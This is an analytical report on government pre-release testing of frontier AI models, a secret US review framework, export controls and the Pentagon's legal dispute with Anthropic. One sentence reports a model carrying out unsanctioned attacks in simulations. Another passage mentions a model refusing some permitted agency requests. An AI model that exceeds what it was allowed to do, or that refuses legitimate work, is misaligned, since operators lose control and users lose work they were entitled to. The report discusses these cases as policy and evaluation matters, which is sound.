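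The pause did not stop CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 or a joint British-American study in July, both of which concerned Chinese models. The July study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack. The "most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5, but the report pools their results and does not name them. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so that score reflects what the models could do without the protections ordinary users encounter.

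UK AISI publishes more about named American companies. In 2026 it reported on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But British ministers also withhold some information. In January 2026, Kanishka Narayan refused to tell Parliament whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and said the institute aimed to publish results where possible.

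Despite those sensitivities, a minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI had been among a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. In October Narayan himself confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The difference may have had good reasons, such as a developer's permission to name the model. Even so, ministers can announce access that reflects well on them while declining to discuss access that the institute has failed to get.

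A parliamentary committee has also had trouble arranging a meeting with UK AISI. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained in September that UK AISI had left his committee's request unconfirmed for almost two months. It then proposed a date when members would be away.

### One test: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. UK AISI was the only non-American government body to receive it for safety testing and published findings six days later, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

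UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

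UK AISI's testers had directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to that equipment, so the failure does not show that it is bad at attacking the equipment itself.

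| | What the public learned | What the public did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Access | UK AISI had the model before release | When access began and on what terms |
| Test conditions | Types of task, number of attempts, computing budget and the lack of defenders | Whether the tested version matched the released one, and which safeguards were on |
| Results | Cyber scores, with earlier models for comparison | Any findings by UK AISI on biological or chemical risk |
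| Advice | Basic security measures for organisations | Any recommendations to Anthropic |
| Changes | Anthropic limited the release to selected partners | Whether UK AISI's findings affected that decision or led to any repairs |

Anthropic's system card does not fill the gaps. It names two outside organisations that tested the model before release, METR and Epoch AI, whose findings Anthropic used in its risk assessment. But it does not name the testers in the section on outside cyber testing. One of these testers reported that an early snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task the tester estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation sounds much like UK AISI's range, but the time estimates differ, so a reader cannot be sure that UK AISI was the tester.

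Anthropic is clearer about who made the decision. It writes that, based on its testing, "we decided" to release the model to a small number of partners for cyber defence. It adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. Anthropic therefore chose the most important safety measure in this case, and neither a government nor a company rule compelled it to.

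The system card also shows that Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review by its own staff. Internal use can be risky if a model has access to a company's systems. A government test timed for the public launch would come too late to inform the decision to allow internal use.

### Washington asks to go first

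Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 to approved partners only, and UK AISI did not get access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) noted that the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

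Later that month Politico reported a possible explanation. ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

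The request has a reasonable basis. If a model can find unknown flaws in American systems, the US government may want time to fix them before another government, even a friendly one, gets access to the model. But the delay means that fewer independent testers see the model before release, and the rest have less time to test it. The delay also affected the better-funded of the two institutes.

It is unclear how consistently the companies followed the request. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told Byrne in a letter that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That could fit the policy if American testers got access to Astra first. De Zoete also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have been following the White House's request,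 or it may have kept the model within the United States for its own commercial or security reasons.

The administration soon reversed its policy. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles III had helped secure it.

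Narayan did not list all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British officials had lost early access to at least one important model and regained access to new ones within about six weeks, without a public decision by either legislature. The public learned of the American request from unnamed officials.

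### Can testers afford to offend developers?

Governments can use test results in ways that a company's own auditor cannot. Two days after UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview, the British government cited them in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned business leaders that AI was making skilled cyberattacks easier. UK AISI also has £360 million in public funding, so it does not need fees from the developers it examines. These advantages, along with access to classified knowledge, make a strong case for having governments test models.

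The objection is that UK AISI and CAISI still depend on the developers for access to the next model. A company that disliked a report could refuse access next time or, less openly, send the model later or allow fewer tests. Testers who expected this might soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to. Outsiders would find this softening very hard to detect, since a softened report on a dangerous model could look much like an honest report on a safe one.

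UK AISI's record suggests that the problem is not as bad as it could be. The institute published its finding of bad behaviour by GPT-6 Astra, and named the model, even though the developer had given it early access. In October it published its investigation of Mythos 5's conduct, soon after Anthropic had left it out of testing Mythos 5.1. If the institute had been unable to risk offending developers, it would probably have published neither.

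The Mythos Preview evaluation is weaker evidence of independence, even though its results were alarming. Anthropic was already saying publicly that the model had made a striking leap in cyber ability, so a government report that agreed could help Anthropic's reputation as much as harm it. An evaluator shows its independence more clearly when it publishes a finding that the developer disputes or wants to keep private. Evaluators may have made such findings without the public ever hearing of them.

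CAISI's record is more worrying. The traceable reports it has published on named models since 2024 concern Chinese ones, whose developers had signed no testing agreements with it. That pattern fits the objection, since CAISI could criticise those companies without losing access. But it also fits the administration's interest in comparing American and Chinese AI, and White House orders better explain what happened after June 2026.

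The White House has interfered with CAISI in other ways. According to Transformer, in April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Chris Fall was director by May, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, but by November the centre again had no permanent head. An evaluator in this position has to worry about offending its own government as well as the companies. Officials who want American developers to beat China may be as reluctant as the developers to publish bad news about the models.

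A legal power to demand access would reduce developers' leverage over testers, but it would not give CAISI the freedom to publish. It also would not fully solve Britain's problem. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so a British law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. A broader law might have left Anthropic, which is based in the United States, with contradictory instructions from two governments.

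## What is known about the unpublished US review framework of 2026?

The 2026 review framework is a seven-page document, dated July 31, that the White House has explained to some companies but refuses to publish. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the source for its length, a list of withheld records that ONCD drew up for a FOIA case. Outsiders know the framework's terms mainly from the order that required it, and otherwise from press reports and how officials handled new models from Anthropic and OpenAI during the summer.

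### From Mythos to the June order

The June order grew out of concern over Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company limited to selected partners in April 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that such models can find flaws in important software that people have overlooked for years, and officials worried that attackers could use them too. The White House prepared an executive order and invited AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the ceremony on May 21. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that he was concerned the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

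Politico published the draft the next day, so outsiders can compare it with the order Trump signed on June 2. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the two as nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The signed order reduced the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, where some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

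Accounts differ on whether the draft would have made the review compulsory. The Next Web reports that it would, but *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, from the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, describes the 90-day submission as voluntary too. EDUCAUSE is probably right, because the two texts are nearly identical, which would be unlikely if the review had changed from compulsory to voluntary. If so, the companies never faced a compulsory review, and what they won in May was a shorter wait.

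### What the order asks of developers

Trump gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified test of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing models that score above the test's threshold. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. These agencies only had to consult NIST, even though it contains CAISI and, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, houses the government's established model-evaluation function.

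Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability, and the order contains no further public definition. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would apparently fall outside the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch errors.

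According to the order, a developer can use the framework to ask officials whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early. The order leaves the procedure to the unpublished document, so a developer reading only the order would not know whom to contact, how long officials may take to classify its model, or what they will do if they find something alarming.

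The order places the 30-day window before a model's release to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the model then stays with those partners, so a developer that allowed the full 30 days could wait considerably longer before selling the model to everyone.

Government access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect developers, since a leaked model would lose much of its commercial value and could help the attackers the review is meant to guard against. The requirements on use could matter as much as those on secrecy. The NSA, which examines the models, also breaks into foreign computer systems, and the order does not settle whether it may use a developer's model in its own operations during the 30 days.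 The Congressional Research Service adds that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Federal systems that hold these details could become targets.

Trump's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies to only one section of the order. It does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after he signed the order.

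### Finished, explained to a few and withheld

Hess (2026) reports in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that, as late as July 29, the industry did not know how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it was truly voluntary. A White House official then said the government had met the August 1 deadline.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But on August 4, shortly before officials briefed the companies, Semafor reported that these three and Meta had still not seen the details. Both reports can be true if the three had read a draft but not the final version, in which case they would still have known more than their rivals.

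Semafor also reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. ONCD's list of withheld records supports this. It includes 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release, the earliest dated June 25, five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore already choosing early users while they wrote the framework, and its seven pages may at least partly record existing practice.

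Officials refused at the briefing to publish the framework but said they would hold a public event to promote it later in August, according to Semafor. In September more than 25 groups asked the White House to release the text. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) notes that the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, groups that agree on little else in technology policy.

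The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to hide test questions and perhaps the threshold, but a weaker reason to hide the rest, since Trump had already published which agencies run the review and how long their access can last. Constantin reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified in August but the framework was not, which suggests that officials then thought they could separate the two. The Croatian outlet tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reports that the classified criteria would go only to developers and researchers who needed them.

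### GOLD EAGLE

Trump's order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a system. The White House announced it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. AI models can find flaws faster than software makers can fix them, and several people using similar models may report the same flaw. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks whether reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the fixes.

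The intake of vulnerability reports is the best-documented part. CISA and the Treasury later launched software that collects and validates these reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases on VINCE, the platform the agency already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws.

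Much less is known about who runs GOLD EAGLE and on what terms. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how sensitive data would be protected, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, but the open-source groups and infrastructure companies involved were unnamed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says it was unclear how private companies would join or what rules would govern the information they shared.

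Protect Democracy asked for the terms of participation given to AI companies, but ONCD's list contains no record described that way. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may have missed the documents or described them differently. A company considering reporting its customers' unpatched flaws would want to know who could see them, because the order directs the Treasury to consult the NSA on the clearinghouse, and the NSA, as an intelligence agency, has uses for unpatched flaws that a software maker doesn't.

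The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse seems to have little power or money of its own. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) finds that it has no power to make companies fix anything. The White House (2026) describes it as using the government's "existing authorities and resources", and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that core legal protections for companies that share cyber information would expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress extended them. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, although the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

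The clearinghouse is legally separate from the review of models, but the two probably overlap in practice. Trusted partners who get early access to a powerful model will use it to search their own systems, and someone has to coordinate their findings.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on June 12, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, describes them as the company's two most powerful models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and can apply to a foreign citizen in California as well as to a shipment abroad.

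According to *The Captured Exception*, a Substack commentary by harmoniousdiscourse, the government sent Anthropic a letter with a rule about foreign users. Anthropic reported that it had no realistic way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off everywhere, including for Americans. If this is right, the shutdown went further than the government had asked, though officials who understood the service could have foreseen that. The letter itself would be better evidence than a commentary on it.

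Only the general reason for the controls is known. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes them to security fears, and the Congressional Research Service mentions a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". Neither identifies a particular test result. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the episode shows how private companies' unvalidated claims can determine public outcomes when no institution exists to check them. It adds that Anthropic's claims about how well it had reduced the risk should not be presumed correct either.

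The controls came seven weeks before the date on the framework, so the Commerce Department cannot have applied the finished standard. Fable 5 was also already on sale, so the government was recalling a product rather than reviewing one before release. The case is therefore poor evidence of how the review works, though it is much better evidence of what a developer has to fear if officials decide that a release was a mistake.

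### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was the next company to release a powerful model, launching GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners. It said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked for the limited start. It had also told them who the partners were. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media, because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The partner stage had lasted twelve days, while the framework was still unwritten or in draft.

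The June 25 message on ONCD's list came one day before that launch. It probably concerned GPT-5.6, although Bot Mutiny's description does not name a model. Officials wrote the list in October, so they may have used the term "covered model" for something they called by another name in June.

GPT-6 Astra is the first major model known to have been submitted since the framework was finished. In early September Altman told Axios that the process had been "productive", according to CBS News. He added that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models became more capable.

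Little else is publicly known about the submission. In the remarks CBS News reports, Altman did not explain which version of Astra the government received, how long it had the model, or whether the safeguards had been removed. He also did not describe any change OpenAI made as a result. A review could be productive because it found a dangerous flaw or, from OpenAI's side, because it ended quickly.

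OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a release starting on September 3 with a limited set of organisations, with wider access over the following days. The best clue to how officials choose such a group is ONCD's explanation for withholding its messages, which said that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD for national-security purposes. The messages run until September 17, two weeks after Astra's launch began. It therefore seems that a developer proposes its own customers and officials tell it which of them may have access first. Whether officials removed any names from OpenAI's list is not public.

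The table puts these pieces in order.

| Stage | What seems to happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The developer asks whether a model is covered, and the NSA director decides | Official text |
| Government access | Officials get the model for up to 30 days under confidentiality terms | Official text |
| Testing | Agencies run cyber assessments like those they ran before the framework | Press report |
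| Choice of partners | The developer sends ONCD a customer list and learns which customers are cleared | Inference from ONCD's description of its records |
| Limited release | Cleared partners use the model first | OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.6; inference for Astra |
| General release | Officials signal that the developer can go ahead | Press report on GPT-5.6; inference for Astra |

### Is the review really voluntary?

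Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now decides what standards powerful models must meet, who can use them early and when the public gets them. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. His argument depends heavily on the order of events. The government restricted Anthropic's models on June 12, and two weeks later OpenAI gave up its planned launch when officials asked. Conner reads the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. He also notes that OpenAI had signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic over a similar one.

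Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the discretion that secret rules give officials. He suggests that they could clear the Republican National Committee for early access before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a model whose developer competes with a company the president's family has invested in. He does not claim that either has happened.

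Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the same description from the other side of politics. He told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Their agreement is significant because the two men have different concerns. Conner wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review, while Thierer objects to the burden on developers.

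The administration replies that nobody has to take part. The order disclaims licensing, and officials have repeatedly described the framework as voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the government as inviting developers rather than compelling them. OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.6 is consistent with this account, since it describes a request.

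A limited release doesn't prove coercion. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview in April, before there was an order, and a company might agree to a short delay because it shares the government's concern or wants the government's business. But Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 more widely on June 26 if officials had not intervened. It is harder to establish what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused.

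The most useful evidence would be how the administration treated a company that declined to cooperate. If a developer had released a covered model without a review, or after officials asked it to wait, and had faced no consequences, the administration's account would look much stronger. Export controls after such a release would do the same for Conner's account. Anthropic's case would support Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests only if Anthropic refused a request before June 12. Anthropic's correspondence with the Commerce Department could show whether it did.

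Officials' exact words to OpenAI in June would also help show how voluntary the review was. A request that mentioned export controls would be close to an order, whereas one that explained a particular flaw and proposed a date would look more like ordinary cooperation. It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed the July 8 approval. If it could have launched on July 7 without consequences, the approval was a courtesy. The framework may contain rules for a developer that refuses a review or withdraws halfway through.

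Outsiders would find a refusal very hard to recognise because neither the classified threshold nor participation in the review is public. If a company releases a strong model without mentioning a review, the model may have fallen below the threshold, or the company may have completed the review quietly or refused it. A lawsuit could bring out some of the evidence, but outsiders might struggle to start one. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, includes an appeal for legal thinkers to work out who, other than the AI companies, would have standing to sue.

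The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Conner's. The administration has shown that it can pull one model from the market and delay another. Any developer planning a release now has to take both into account, so the administration's requests carry much of the force of licence conditions. But the evidence does not establish that every developer of a covered model needs approval, or that officials would punish one that released a model without it.

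### Who gains from rules that few can read?

The companies that officials briefed gained time to prepare. A developer that knows the procedure can schedule a government review alongside its own final tests, have a secure version of the model ready and warn its customers of a delay, while uninformed rivals have to guess. The Next Web treats the review as a compliance cost, which is lower when a company knows the terms in advance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had a further advantage because they could comment on a draft. According to tportal, an official told Axios that the administration was working with many more companies than these three, but tportal's account includes no list of them.

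The briefed companies also bear most of the burden. OpenAI lost twelve days of general sales of GPT-5.6, while a small developer with models far below the threshold loses nothing. The briefed companies' advantage becomes serious when a smaller company nears the threshold but cannot tell how close it is. It may hold back a model that officials would have ignored, or release one that they wanted to see.

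Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the models. These developers could let the government examine a model for 30 days, but the next stage suits them badly because a partner with a copy of the weights could leak them. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from its own servers in June, but an open developer could not have recalled a published model from thousands of private computers. Open developers therefore have more reason than other developers to learn where the threshold lies before release, but officials largely left them out of the briefings. The Next Web suggests that including them would answer most of the competition complaint.

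Customers also have a stake, because a bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find and fix its own flaws first, and perhaps build products around the model. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* calls the criteria for trusted partners a significant and still undefined competitive consideration. If officials choose partners from developers' customer lists, an organisation that isn't already a customer has little chance of being chosen. That would be at odds with another part of Trump's order, which asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are less likely than large technology and finance companies to be among a developer's favoured early users.

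The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A water utility, for example, could then check whether it qualified without learning anything about the classified test. Published criteria would also constrain officials, who can now treat similar applicants differently without breaking any published rule.

Allied governments are in the weakest position because the order does not mention them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several unanswered questions, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. When ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished, British officials could not tell from any public text whether this was a standing rule or a decision about particular models. Other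 allies that want the access Britain regained in October have no published procedure to follow.

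## Who sets the limits in military and intelligence contracts?

Outsiders had seen very little of the terms on which the military buys AI models until early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed two of those terms and Anthropic went to court.

### How models reach military users

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's award ran for two years and covered the use of AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That ruling is the fullest public account of how a frontier developer supplies the military.

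Agencies also get models through other companies. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. The partners agree to Anthropic's usage policy, so limits on what the military may do with a model can appear in a contract that the Pentagon did not sign.

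Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operations. After approval, Anthropic cannot change the model, shut it down or read what users ask it. It can only supply a newly trained replacement.

The Pentagon usually announces the value and general purpose of a large award, but it seldom publishes the permitted uses, the safeguards, or how the military's model differs from the commercial one. The court record contains important details that were missing from the announcement of Anthropic's $200 million award. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Claude Gov also lacked the commercial version's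 ability to intervene when it detected harmful activity. It only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

### Two refused uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

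Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that a better model might remove. It opposed surveillance partly because, it argued, AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A use could therefore be lawful simply because legislators had never considered it.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy with a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the dispute, quotes the memorandum as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints". After that, Hegseth could not have accepted Anthropic's terms without making an exception to the policy.

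Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language between December and early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth met him on February 24 and, by Anthropic's undisputed account, called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that these threats were contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

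Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but held that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have applied even to work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot supplier using Claude to write its advertisements.

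The formal designation followed on March 3, under two statutes. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the company wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. On March 4 he wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

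### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin blocked one designation and the wider bans on March 26. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The article also cites the Washington Post's finding that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. That use is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too risky to buy, though the military could hardly have replaced such deeply embedded software in a month.

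On April 8, a panel of federal appeals judges in Washington left the other designation in force. The judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed their reluctance to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war against what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

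Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before punishing it. She also found that Hegseth had misused the procurement statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It relied instead on a lack of "trust", and Lin found that the distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism.

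Lin's ruling did not give Anthropic a right to dictate terms. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's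 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company meant well, but found that motive did not matter under this statute.

Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The Pentagon had skipped procedures that the statute requires before an exclusion, but the majority considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

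The two courts disagree less about the technology than their results suggest. Anthropic cannot interfere with a model once it is deployed, and the government stopped claiming that it could, but Anthropic does decide how to train the next one. Katsas reasoned that a company willing to enforce its contract through training might supply a model that would "fail to engage" when a defence system needed it, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him.

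There is little evidence for that fear. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority counted past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them. Lin had also found nothing in the Pentagon's record to explain why the Pentagon's own testing would miss a hidden refusal. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that no test reproduces every situation in a war, but it had not made that argument in the record.

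On the majority's reading of the statute, every leading developer, not just Anthropic, "manipulates" its product by training its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The defence secretary would then largely decide whether a developer's safety training counts as a national-security risk.

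On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

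Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction stops the wider bans, so civilian agencies can use Claude, as can contractors in their non-Pentagon work. The Pentagon's exclusion may also have been incomplete. Lin cited news reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

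### What OpenAI accepted

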